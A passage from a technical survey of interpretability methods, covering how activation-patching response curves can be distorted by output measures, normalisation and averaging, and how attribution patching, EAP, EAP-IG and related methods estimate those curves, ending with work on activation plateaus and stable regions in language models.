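| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 0.75 | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 2.00 | No |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 3.86 | No |

The probability follows an S-curve and the accuracy jumps at α = 0.5, although nothing before the softmax has a threshold there. The log-probability changes little at first and then falls at a nearly constant rate. KL divergence is zero at α = 0 and is never negative, so a smooth KL curve must start flat whatever the network computes. A flat start alone is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

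The probability curve appears to have a longer plateau when the model is more confident. If the plateau ends once a metric has changed by 5% of its endpoint effect, the probability in the table has a plateau up to α = 0.17. If the logit difference fell in a straight line from 8 to −8 instead, the plateau would extend to 0.32. In both cases, the logit difference reaches the 5% threshold at α = 0.05. Two models whose logit differences fall equally straight could therefore appear to differ in robustness just because one is more confident.

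Heimersheim and Nanda show the same distortion in GPT-2 medium on a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, using a plot with the patched layer on the horizontal axis. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference appears as a jump in probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Probability can also hide a component that works against the correct answer. In a denoising experiment by Zhang and Nanda, the corrupted run gave the original name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to suppress the correct name scored −0.022. This was within two standard deviations of the average head, so the probability measure did not detect it, although the logit difference did. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability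 fell to 0.0005, and the measure did not detect either of the two known suppressing heads. On a response curve, probability would likewise stay flat near zero while the logit difference steadily worsened.

*SALVE* (2025) suppresses a learned feature in an image classifier and finds that accuracy on the "Church" class holds steady, then drops sharply beyond a critical strength. The pattern recurs across ten initialisations of the network that learned the features, so it is probably not specific to one training run. But the curve is hard to interpret because accuracy changes only when another class overtakes "Church". A gradual decline in the "Church" score would produce the same sharp drop if the class led by a similar margin in most of the images. Plotting this margin for each image as suppression increases would show whether the underlying change is gradual or sudden.

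The logit difference is usually the best measure for judging shape, because each component's direct contribution to it is nearly linear. But a change in the difference can come from either logit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run tends to give the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and appear to restore the right answer. Plotting the two logits separately reveals this. Since all of these measures come from the same output, calculating several takes almost no extra compute once the run is finished.

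### When normalisation makes the shape

Even a logit difference is computed after the final normalisation, which can make an otherwise linear response curve nonlinear. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the researcher sets the second coordinate to zero, the vector becomes (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). The first coordinate has risen from 0.6 to 1, although the researcher changed only the second. Many models divide by the root mean square instead of the length, but for vectors with the same number of coordinates the two differ only by a constant factor.

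With partial removal, the second part is 4(1 − α), and the normalised first part is

3 / √(9 + 16(1 − α)²)

This gives 0.60, 0.71, 0.83, 0.95 and 1 at the five strengths. The curve is a gentle S, steepest near α = 0.47. The normalised second part goes from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.55, 0.32 and 0. Most of that drop comes at the higher strengths, so half removal has only about 31% of the full effect on the second part. If the denominator stays at 5, the first part is always 0.6 and the second falls in a straight line.

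The same problem occurs when the replacement activation is the same size as the original. Suppose the untouched part is still 3, and patching moves two other coordinates from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The whole vector has length 5 at both ends, but halfway it is (3, 2, 2), with length 4.12. After normalisation, the untouched part goes from 0.60 to 0.73 and back to 0.60. This produces a hump with no endpoint effect, purely because the straight line between two vectors of equal length passes through shorter ones. Checking the normalisation only at α = 1 would miss it.

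A researcher can save the normalisation denominator from the untouched run and reuse it at every strength. If a bend in the curve disappears, rescaling caused it. The test can cover the final normalisation alone or every normalisation after the intervention, since each layer also normalises its input. The ordinary curve still describes how the whole model responds, because people use the model without frozen denominators. Comparing it with the frozen curve only shows how much of the shape comes from rescaling.

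Ahmad and colleagues measured the size of this effect when swapping one or two neurons for their counterfactual values in three models that judge statements true or false. Across 50 pairs of statements per model, complete replacement changed the final scaling factor by at most 8%. They also point out that the factor is always positive in any model, so rescaling alone cannot turn a component's contribution from harmful to helpful. They did not measure the effect for deletion, where removing a large vector tends to shrink the stream, and they keep the frozen denominator as a control for that case.

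### When averaging makes the shape

Papers usually plot the average over many prompts, and this average curve can have a shape that no single prompt's curve has. Suppose the output on each prompt is 1 until some threshold and 0 after it. The average at strength α is then the share of prompts whose threshold is above α. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 1 − α, so the average is a straight line even though the output on each prompt changes abruptly.

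Averaging curves across prompts can make abrupt changes look gradual, but not the reverse. The slope of an average can never be steeper than the steepest individual slope, so an abrupt average requires abrupt changes on at least some prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues plot a mean, so the proportional growth they found could come from either gradual or abrupt changes on individual prompts.

The obvious remedy is to plot a separate curve for each prompt. With hundreds of prompts, it may be easier to look at the distribution of outputs at one intermediate strength. At α = 0.5 in the example, the output is 1 for half of the prompts and 0 for the other half, whereas it would be 0.5 for all of them if every curve were straight. It also helps to shift each curve so that its half-effect point is at zero before averaging. An abrupt change that the prompts share then stays visible in the average,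 even if it occurs at a different strength for each prompt.

A few extreme prompts can distort an average, so it helps to check prompts individually, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues do in a binary experiment on GPT-2 small. Replacing all 144 heads lowers the average logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit. Replacing all the heads also had the smaller effect on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs.

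The same α may also move different prompts different fractions of the way to their counterfactuals. With mean ablation, this happens when one of the two values is more common than the other. Ahmad and colleagues add that the fraction can be large when the two values are close together. If the mean is 10.0 and a prompt has the value 10.3 with a counterfactual of 10.1, complete mean ablation moves the value 1.5 times the distance to the counterfactual. Measuring strength along each prompt's own counterfactual line avoids this, but leaves almost no distance to cover when the two values are nearly equal.

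Prompts can also start from different baselines. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength at the neurons they swapped and fitted straight lines to the contribution of later components. A single line fitted to true and false statements together had a median R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.50 to 0.76, depending on the model. Giving the two classes the same slope but separate intercepts raised this to between 0.82 and 0.91. For Mistral, the pooled line predicted the contribution at strengths left out of the fit worse than a constant would have, with an R² of −0.41.

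### Controls, spacing and cost

Almost any sufficiently large disturbance might produce a smooth, growing response, so a curve needs comparison curves. *Cultural Binding Heads* compares its knockouts with 100 random selections of heads from the same layers in each of four models. None of the 400 random selections had as large an effect as the identified heads, and their average effect was within 0.2% of zero. This shows that completely removing the identified heads has an unusually large effect. A control for the curve's shape should also test the random selections at intermediate strengths, as Gong and colleagues do with matched random heads at five strengths.

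Random heads may write smaller vectors than the heads under study. A stricter control moves the same head's activation the same distance in a random direction, which tests whether the reference value matters or whether any change of that size would have the same effect. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) handles size differently. It shrinks one part of a model's weight matrices, rather than its activations, and in one version deletes that part completely, then rescales to restore the original norm.

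That paper also fixed its multipliers of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 before evaluation, so that nobody could pick the most striking strength afterwards. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.9 points at the first reduction, from 57.8% to 53.9%, and by 7.1 points at the second, to 46.8%. Each accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. If the errors are independent, the 3.2-point difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so these three values are compatible with a straight line as well as with a curve that falls faster later. Comparing the answers question by question would probably give a more precise estimate of that difference.

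The spacing between tested strengths limits both the features a curve can show and the steepest slope it can measure. Steps of 0.25 miss any dip that lies entirely between 0.25 and 0.5. A sudden drop of 1 appears as a slope of −4 with steps of 0.25, −10 with steps of 0.1 and −100 with steps of 0.01. As the steps shrink, the estimate for a steep but continuous slope settles at a fixed value. If the estimate keeps growing, the steps are still too large to resolve the change. Repeatedly halving the interval around a single crossing locates it in fewer runs than refining the whole grid, and five extra runs reduce an uncertainty of 0.25 to less than 0.01.

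Testing a fitted curve at strengths not used to fit it is a stricter check than measuring how closely it matches the original points. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, then tested them without refitting at 0.25 and 0.75. The median error was 9% of a component's response range, and R² at the new strengths was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. They acknowledge that these results support a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. The results are still good evidence against a component that does nothing until some strength and then switches on. Most of the responses levelled off beyond complete replacement, so the lines would have been wrong there.

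Each strength requires its own forward pass (one run of the network). For P prompts, C components and K strengths above zero, a counterfactual experiment requires P(2 + CK) passes, including one untouched run and one run to collect reference values for each prompt. With 100 prompts and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a binary experiment (K = 1) requires 14,600 passes, and ten strengths require 144,200. To reduce the computation, a researcher can save the activations computed before the intervention and rerun only the later layers, which make up about a quarter of the network for a head in the tenth of twelve layers.

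Plotting curves only for heads with a large endpoint effect saves passes but misses components like |2x − 1|. Screening every head at α = 0.5 and α = 1 would catch that case and take 29,000 passes. Running the other eight strengths for the ten most interesting heads adds 8,000, for a total of 37,000. This would still miss some components, such as one that affects the output only around α = 0.25. Repeating the ten curves with frozen normalisation takes another 10,000 passes. Testing 20 random directions for each of the ten heads at all ten strengths would take 200,000 passes, more than plotting a curve for every head in the model. Testing them at only three strengths reduces this to 60,000.

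## Gradient methods as readings of the same curve

Those pass counts grow quickly when a researcher tests the connections between components instead of whole heads. Removing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections separately on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million forward passes, even at a single strength. Gradient methods replace most of those runs with an estimate. The *gradient* of the output measure with respect to an activation is how fast the measure changes with each of the activation's coordinates. One backward pass works back from the output to compute the gradients for every activation in the network, and it takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes.

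The gradient also gives the slope of the response curve. As α increases, the activation moves in the direction r − h, so by the chain rule

M′(α) = (r − h) · g(α)

where g(α) is the gradient at strength α, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. With h = (4, 2) and r = (0, 6), the direction is (−4, 4). If the gradient at α = 0 is (0.5, 0.25), the initial slope is −2 + 1 = −1.

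*Attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of complete replacement from the initial slope: M(1) − M(0) ≈ M′(0). Each prompt requires one forward pass to collect the reference values, then a forward and a backward pass on the prompt itself. For the 100 prompts and 144 heads in the earlier example, that makes 200 forward and 100 backward passes instead of 14,600 forward passes.

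### From the initial slope to the endpoint effect

The fundamental theorem of calculus connects the slope to the endpoint effect. The total change in a quantity is the integral of its rate of change, so

M(1) − M(0) = ∫₀¹ M′(α) dα = (r − h) · ∫₀¹ g(α) dα

The second step substitutes the chain-rule expression and factors out r − h, which is the same at every strength. Activation patching measures the left-hand side directly, with one run at α = 1. *Integrated gradients* computes the right-hand side by averaging the gradient along the path from h to r. Attribution patching is exact when the slope stays at its starting value along the whole path, or when its later changes cancel out.

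The identity holds if M is continuous and is differentiable except at a finite number of points, so it still holds when ReLU produces corners in the curve. It fails for accuracy on a single prompt because accuracy jumps from 1 to 0 at one strength and has zero slope everywhere else. The integral would therefore be 0, although the endpoint effect is 1.

A simple function shows how much the initial slope can differ from the total change. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x when x is between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 above that. Moving x from 2 to 0 gives x = 2 − 2α. The output is 1 until α = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0, like the OR unit in the last section. The initial slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but the output falls by 1. The slope along the path is 0 for the first half and −2 for the second, so its average is −1, which is the true change. Researchers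 often call this failure *saturation*, since the input starts so far above the point where the function flattens that a small reduction doesn't change the output.

For a single component, integrated gradients slowly approximates a number that one forward pass would give exactly. Like activation patching, it also misses the dip in |2x − 1|, because the slopes of −2 and +2 average to zero. Attribution patching gives −2 here, which is a wrong estimate of the endpoint effect but does show that the output depends on x.

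The initial slope and the endpoint effect are more useful together, because a difference between them shows that the curve is bent. They differed in all three bent curves in the last section. A researcher who has already patched every head at full strength can therefore find many such curves by adding one backward pass per prompt, without running any intermediate strength. The comparison misses a curve that bends and then bends back, so that its initial slope happens to match its endpoint effect.

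### Adding up a finite number of slopes

In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few points, and the choice of points affects the result. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses m evenly spaced points, including the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end. With m = 5, the points in the example are x = 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The gradient of f is 0 at the first three and 1 at the last two, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an estimated fall of 0.8, but the actual fall is 1.

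In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) write the sum from the other end, so it includes x = 0 and leaves out x = 2. Three of the five gradients are then 1, and the estimate is 1.2. Four points at the middles of four equal steps (x = 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25) give exactly 1.0. The exact match is partly luck, because the corner at x = 1 falls on the boundary between two steps. With five midpoints, one lands on the corner, and the estimate is 0.8 or 1.2 depending on which slope the software assigns there.

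On smooth curves the midpoint rule has a more dependable advantage. Doubling the number of steps cuts its error to about a quarter, but only about halves the error of a sum that includes just one end. For example, the late-falling curve 4(1 − α²) has slope −8α and a total change of −4. A five-point sum that includes the clean end gives −3.2, while the midpoint rule gives −4 with a single point. A researcher can check any such sum by actually patching a sample of components and comparing the measured changes with the estimates.

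Hanna and colleagues report that the inventors of integrated gradients recommend 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%. When Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 steps on three tasks, any number above 2 gave about equally good circuits. They suggest that this is because activations from two closely matched prompts are near each other, whereas the usual reference in image classification is a completely black image. They also suggest that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

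### How well the initial slope predicted real patches

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early comparison of the two kinds of patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They patched the connections between components, called *edges*. Patching an edge from component u to component v changes what v receives from u, while every other component still receives u's original output. For their closest comparison, they used a small attention-only transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, because it was feasible to actually patch every edge in that model.

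The two sets of scores agreed only weakly. A line fitted to them had an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. The slope is poor evidence for that, because a weak correlation flattens a fitted line by itself. If they used ordinary least squares, dividing the slope by the correlation of 0.52 (the square root of R²) gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, about 1.02. The two methods' scores were then about equally spread out, and swapping the axes would also have given a slope of about one half. The methods disagreed more about individual edges than about the general size of effects.

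To find out why the prediction was far off for some edges, Syed and colleagues took the most extreme outlier and moved its activation gradually from the clean to the corrupted value. Corrupting this edge slightly raised the logit difference. The curve was concave, climbing steeply at first and then bending downwards, so the initial slope predicted too large a rise. They found the same shape for other outliers, on edges that start at the embeddings, the initial vectors for each token and position. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input, and they did not find this problem on edges between later components. They chose these outliers because the prediction failed badly on them, so the results explain the largest errors but do not show how common bent curves are among ordinary edges.

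Despite its poor estimates, the method was good at selecting edges. Syed and colleagues ranked all the edges by the absolute size of their scores and kept the highest, which they called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an automated search that actually patches edges, at recovering circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. Selection only requires important edges to score higher than unimportant ones, so large errors in the estimated size of an effect can be harmless. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect references. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to examine the rest.

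### Averaging gradients over blended prompts

EAP scores the edge from u to v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (gradient at the input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. One backward pass is enough for all the edges because v's input is a sum, so every edge that ends at v shares the same gradient. But the gradient comes from the clean run alone, and any edge with a flat start to its curve gets a score near zero.

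This happens to every edge when KL divergence is the output measure, because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where its gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues wanted to use KL divergence because it applies to any task, including those without a single rival answer.

Their method, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions, runs the model forwards and backwards on each mixture, and averages the gradients at the input of v. Like EAP, it then multiplies the gradient by z′ᵤ − zᵤ. With KL divergence, the gradient is still zero for the mixture that is entirely the clean prompt, but generally not for the other four.

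Hanna and colleagues tested the scores by using them to build circuits in GPT-2 small. They gave every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value and measured *faithfulness*, the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the circuit preserves. EAP-IG with the task's own measure did as well as or better than EAP on all six tasks. Its faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 for small circuits on a task about comparing years, and by at least 0.2 on a task about naming the country of a capital city.

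On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness below 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and many of their heads had no incoming edges, so Hanna and colleagues' procedure pruned those heads. On naming a word's category (a diamond is a gem), EAP's circuit was only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP-IG with KL divergence had reached it by that size.

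EAP-IG found higher-scoring circuits than real patching on some tasks but not all. On the Mary and John task, circuits chosen by real patching soon scored above 0.8, while those from EAP and from EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6. On the category task, circuits from EAP-IG with KL divergence scored higher than those from real patching. Hanna and colleagues treat the category result with caution, since a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the correct answer. Scoring edges one at a time is also an imperfect way to choose a set of them.

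Most of EAP-IG's gain over EAP seems to come from adding the gradient at the other end of the path, and little from the points between. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, and EAP-IG outperformed this simpler method only on subject–verb agreement. Venhoff and colleagues chose the two-gradient version because it requires less computation.

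### One input moved, or all of them

The identity proved above applies when one activation changes and everything before and beside it stays fixed. If several activations change together, their slopes add up to the combined effect, which can be quite different from the effect of each one alone.

Let f = xy, and move x and y together from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so that x = y = 1 − α. The gradient with respect to x is y, so the fall in output that the integral assigns to x is

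∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 1/2

By symmetry y also gets 1/2, and the two add up to the total fall of 1. But setting either input alone to zero, with the other still at 1, also makes the output fall by 1, so the joint path gives each input half of its individual effect. More steps cannot correct this, because the integral is already exact for that path.

The smooth OR unit from the last section, x + y − xy, gives the same joint scores for a different reason. Its gradient with respect to x is 1 − y. On the joint path this equals α, which also integrates to 1/2. The table shows the fall in output that each method assigns to x.

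| Unit | Remove x alone | Gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient at (0, 0) | Joint path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: xy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR: x + y − xy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Attribution patching from the clean run is exact for both units, because each is linear in x when y is fixed. The joint path gives 1/2 for both, so it does not distinguish them. The average of the two end gradients is also 1/2 for both, which makes the good performance of Hanna and colleagues' two-gradient version less surprising. Their version combines the initial slope of noising, which is nonzero only for the AND input, with the initial slope of denoising, which is nonzero only for the OR input.

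The value 1/2 is wrong for both units as an estimate of the effect of removing x alone, but it is useful for both when a researcher is deciding whether to include x in a circuit. A circuit that lacks both inputs of the OR unit fails, even though single removals give each input a score of zero.

EAP-IG follows a joint path, because blending the prompts changes every activation at once. Its scores should therefore differ from the effects of single patches even with unlimited steps, and Hanna and colleagues' measurements fit this. EAP and EAP-IG had errors of similar size. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's top edges overlapped more with those found by real patching only among the first 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit. The toy units suggest one reason for this, though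 the experiments do not isolate it from other causes.

Blending prompts also makes each activation change nonlinearly. Suppose the input x moves from 1 to 0, a component computes u = x², and the output is u². Setting u to zero lowers the output by 1. Along a straight path in u, the output's gradient with respect to u is 2u, which averages 1, so integrated gradients is exact. Along a straight path in x, the same gradient is 2x², which averages 2/3. Multiplying by the size of the change in u gives 2/3 instead of 1, even though this network has only one component.

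Avoiding both problems requires interpolating each activation separately. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, five steps would take 720 forward and backward passes per prompt, while 144 forward passes would measure the endpoint effects exactly. Hanna and colleagues also tested interpolating the activations of one sublayer at a time, which was slower than EAP-IG and performed about as well. Heads in the same layer still move together under this method, so they share credit as x and y do.

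Papers often blur the distinction between these paths when describing EAP-IG. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) gives a formula that interpolates activations and cites Hanna and colleagues for its five steps, although their formula interpolates input embeddings. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses EAP-IG to decide where to edit a model's knowledge, also defines the path over one edge's activation. Its formula for plain EAP multiplies the activation by the gradient, which corresponds to moving the activation toward zero, while its formula for EAP-IG starts from a corrupted value. Taken literally, the two formulas differ in reference value as well as in how they treat the slope.

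In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) take gradients along an explicit path between an unsteered and a steered run. Both runs use the same prompt, so they interpolate the hidden state at the steering layer, in ten steps, instead of interpolating between prompts. This amounts to taking gradients as the steering coefficient increases from a tenth of its full value to all of it.

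### Benchmarks and rivals since 2025

EAP-IG has become a common default for finding circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses it throughout, and *MINAR* (2026) adapts both EAP and EAP-IG to graph neural networks, which process nodes and links instead of text.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison with other approaches. The benchmark has four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It uses language models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and their faithfulness is plotted against size. One score is the area under this curve, and the other is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 improves the first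 score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second, because it performs better than the model it is supposed to explain.

Mueller and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that attribution methods and methods that train a mask by gradient descent are best at finding circuits. Cheng and colleagues cite the benchmark when they call EAP-IG state of the art. The benchmark ranks methods by how well the edges they select preserve behaviour at full replacement, not by how accurately they estimate any single response curve.

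Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, try to improve the path. On an edge in the Mary and John task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path and appreciable only in between, and they regard the flat parts as a source of error. To avoid regions where the gradient vanishes, their path takes each step in the direction that most rapidly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. On six tasks in GPT-2 models of three sizes, they report gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

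The result is useful for selecting edges, but the argument about error is flawed, because a part of the response curve that really is flat should add nothing to the total. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), averaging the gradient only where it is not zero gives 1, and multiplying by the distance of 2 predicts a fall of 2, twice the true value. A curved path can give the right total if each gradient is multiplied by the path's step at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, so the fundamental theorem no longer guarantees the right total. Its faithfulness gains are evidence that its scores rank edges well, not that they are closer to the endpoint effect.

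Methods with good benchmark results can also differ widely in which components they rank as important. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total score constant from layer to layer. Across six tasks and five models, the two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. At one circuit size, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

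Both methods approximate the effect of patching, so with such a low correlation, at least one of them must be inaccurate. EAP-IG's circuits were also not very specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, compared with 5.4 points for relevance patching. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. A circuit could be faithful because the model depends on these large blocks in general, without revealing much about how the model does a particular task.

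Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use no path in *Beyond Patching*. They rank components without corrupted prompts, because the choice of corrupted prompt can change which circuit a patching method finds. They take 100 prompts for a task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. They average the gradients over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. For the attention heads and the MLP of each layer, they then use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation among the averaged gradients. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way and the head has a large share of those directions relative to its number of weights.

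They report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M. On the Mary and John task, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, and EAP-IG does about equally well. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients alone did little better than a random order, so the gain comes from the shared directions. The evaluation still patches heads with activations from corrupted prompts, and the loss still compares the right answer with a wrong one. The ranking itself uses only gradients from unmodified runs, with no reference value or strength, so it gives no information about how the output changes as an activation moves away from its original value.

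## Flat stretches and sudden changes between two real activations

As researchers move a model's activation from one real value to another, the output often barely changes at first, switches within a short range of strengths, then barely changes again. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) described this pattern in GPT-2, and later studies have traced how it depends on training, model size and depth.

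### Changing the last word

The basic experiment compares two prompts that differ only in their last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, use "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same words ending in "in", which it continues with "a". The procedure has five steps:

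1. Run both prompts and save the residual stream at the last position after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
2. Run the first prompt again, replace that vector with A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers run.
3. Record the residual stream at the last position after the final layer, just before the model converts it into logits.
4. Measure the distance d(α) between this vector and the one from the untouched run.
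5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 1, and plot d(α)/d(1).

At α = 1, this reproduces the run on the second prompt exactly, because the two runs are identical at all earlier positions.

Unlike KL divergence, d(α) does not have to start flat. For small α, it is roughly α times the length of the output's rate of change, so it rises linearly from the start unless the output responds weakly there. A flat start in d(α) is therefore evidence of a plateau.

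A flat end is weaker evidence, because d(α) would also stay constant if the output kept changing but remained the same distance from the first output. Researchers who repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Large in 2025 measured the distance from both ends, *a* from the first output and *b* from the second, and plotted a/(a + b). This ratio can also mislead, since any output equally far from both ends scores 0.5, even one that resembles neither. Janiak and colleagues also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions. It changed in much the same way as the distance, so the model's predictions also change suddenly at the jump.

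They tried six pairs of prompts on Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, and labelled three pairs dissimilar and three similar.

| Shared text | Two endings | Label | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | Dissimilar | Flat, jump, flat |
| He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | Dissimilar | Flat, jump, flat |
| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | Dissimilar | Flat, jump, flat |
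| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | Similar | Nearly straight |
| In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | Similar | Nearly straight |
| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | Similar | Nearly straight |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains *stable regions*. Small changes to the activation hardly affect the output within a region but affect it a lot at the region's boundary. On this account, the two activations in a dissimilar pair lie in different regions, and those in a similar pair probably lie in the same one.

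The straight curves are harder to interpret than the jumps, because dividing by d(1) hides how far the output moved. Suppose d(1) is 100 for a dissimilar pair and 2 for a similar one. Without the division, the similar pair's curve would look flat next to the other, as expected if A and B share a region. But if d(1) were 100 for both, the straight curve would mean that the similar pair's output changed just as much, without any plateau. The distance between A and B also matters, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Plotting the raw distances alongside the relative curves would distinguish these cases.

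### Training and model size

To test more than six examples, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from a collection of English books. They used two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The two passages in each pair differ in all their words, but the experiment still patches only the last position. So at α = 1, the model combines the second passage's final vector with the first passage's earlier text, a combination that matches neither original run.

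The median curve was sharper in larger models. This can happen just because the jumps on different pairs line up more closely, so Janiak and colleagues also measured the steepest slope of each pair's own relative curve. The median of these slopes, which would be 1 if every curve were a straight line, also rose with model size.

Larger models usually have more layers, so the effects of size and depth are hard to separate here. For example, OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32. But the two larger Qwen2 models both have 28, so the number of layers can't explain any difference in sharpness between them.

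Training has a clearer effect. The curves were close to straight in models with random weights and became sharper as the models trained on more text. OLMo-1B stopped sharpening earlier than OLMo-7B. The transformer architecture alone is therefore not enough to produce plateaus. But the curves may be straight in untrained models because their layers add little to the residual stream compared with what they receive, which would make the output follow the input almost linearly. Shuffling the weights of a trained model would be a stricter control, because this would keep the sizes of the weights but remove what the model had learned.

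Sharper curves could mean that the boundaries get narrower or that a typical pair of prompts becomes more likely to have a boundary between them. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues took two-dimensional slices through the residual stream of OLMo-7B, each passing through three real activations. They coloured these three points red, green and blue, and coloured every other point by how close the model's output there was to its output at each of the three. Before training, the slice was a smooth blend of colours. Over checkpoints up to 2,750 billion tokens, patches of solid colour emerged and the borders between them narrowed. In a few other slices, existing regions also seemed to split, so both explanations may be partly right.

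Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't give the Gemma model's size or version. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) do find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, meaning that its later layers respond weakly to small changes in an early activation. They rotate the activation toward directions that represent concepts such as gender, keeping its length fixed, instead of moving it in a straight line toward another prompt's activation. The Gemma exception therefore doesn't show that all Gemma models lack plateaus. It could come from the straight path, the model or the pairs of prompts, and running both experiments on the same Gemma model would narrow this down.

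### The comparison with polytopes

Researchers already had a way to divide a ReLU network's inputs into regions. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network computes a single linear function. The set of inputs that share one on/off pattern is called a *polytope*, and a network can have an enormous number of them.

Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. The MLPs of Qwen2-0.5B contain *gates*, units that control how much of a signal passes through. For each pair of prompts, they counted how many gates in the last layer had a different sign at the two ends of the path. Usually hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates did, while the response curve typically had only one jump. The count leaves out gates in earlier layers and gates that switch and then switch back, so it underestimates how many polytope boundaries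 the path crosses.

This argument is incomplete, because a region contains many polytopes only if gates switch *within* it. On a plateau, the input to the last layer may hardly change, so most of that layer's gates could switch together at the jump. Comparing the two ends of the path cannot rule this out. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about size is indirect.

The experiments on GPT-2 Large come closer to testing it. Its MLP units have no exact on/off point, so the researchers treated a unit as on when its output was positive. They counted how many units switched at each step along the path and divided by how far the MLP's input had moved. In every layer, this density rose moderately at the jump and nowhere else. It did not rise from zero, which suggests that some units also switch along the plateaus. That would support the claim about size, although switching is more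 concentrated at the boundary than the end-to-end count shows.

### Which layers make the jump

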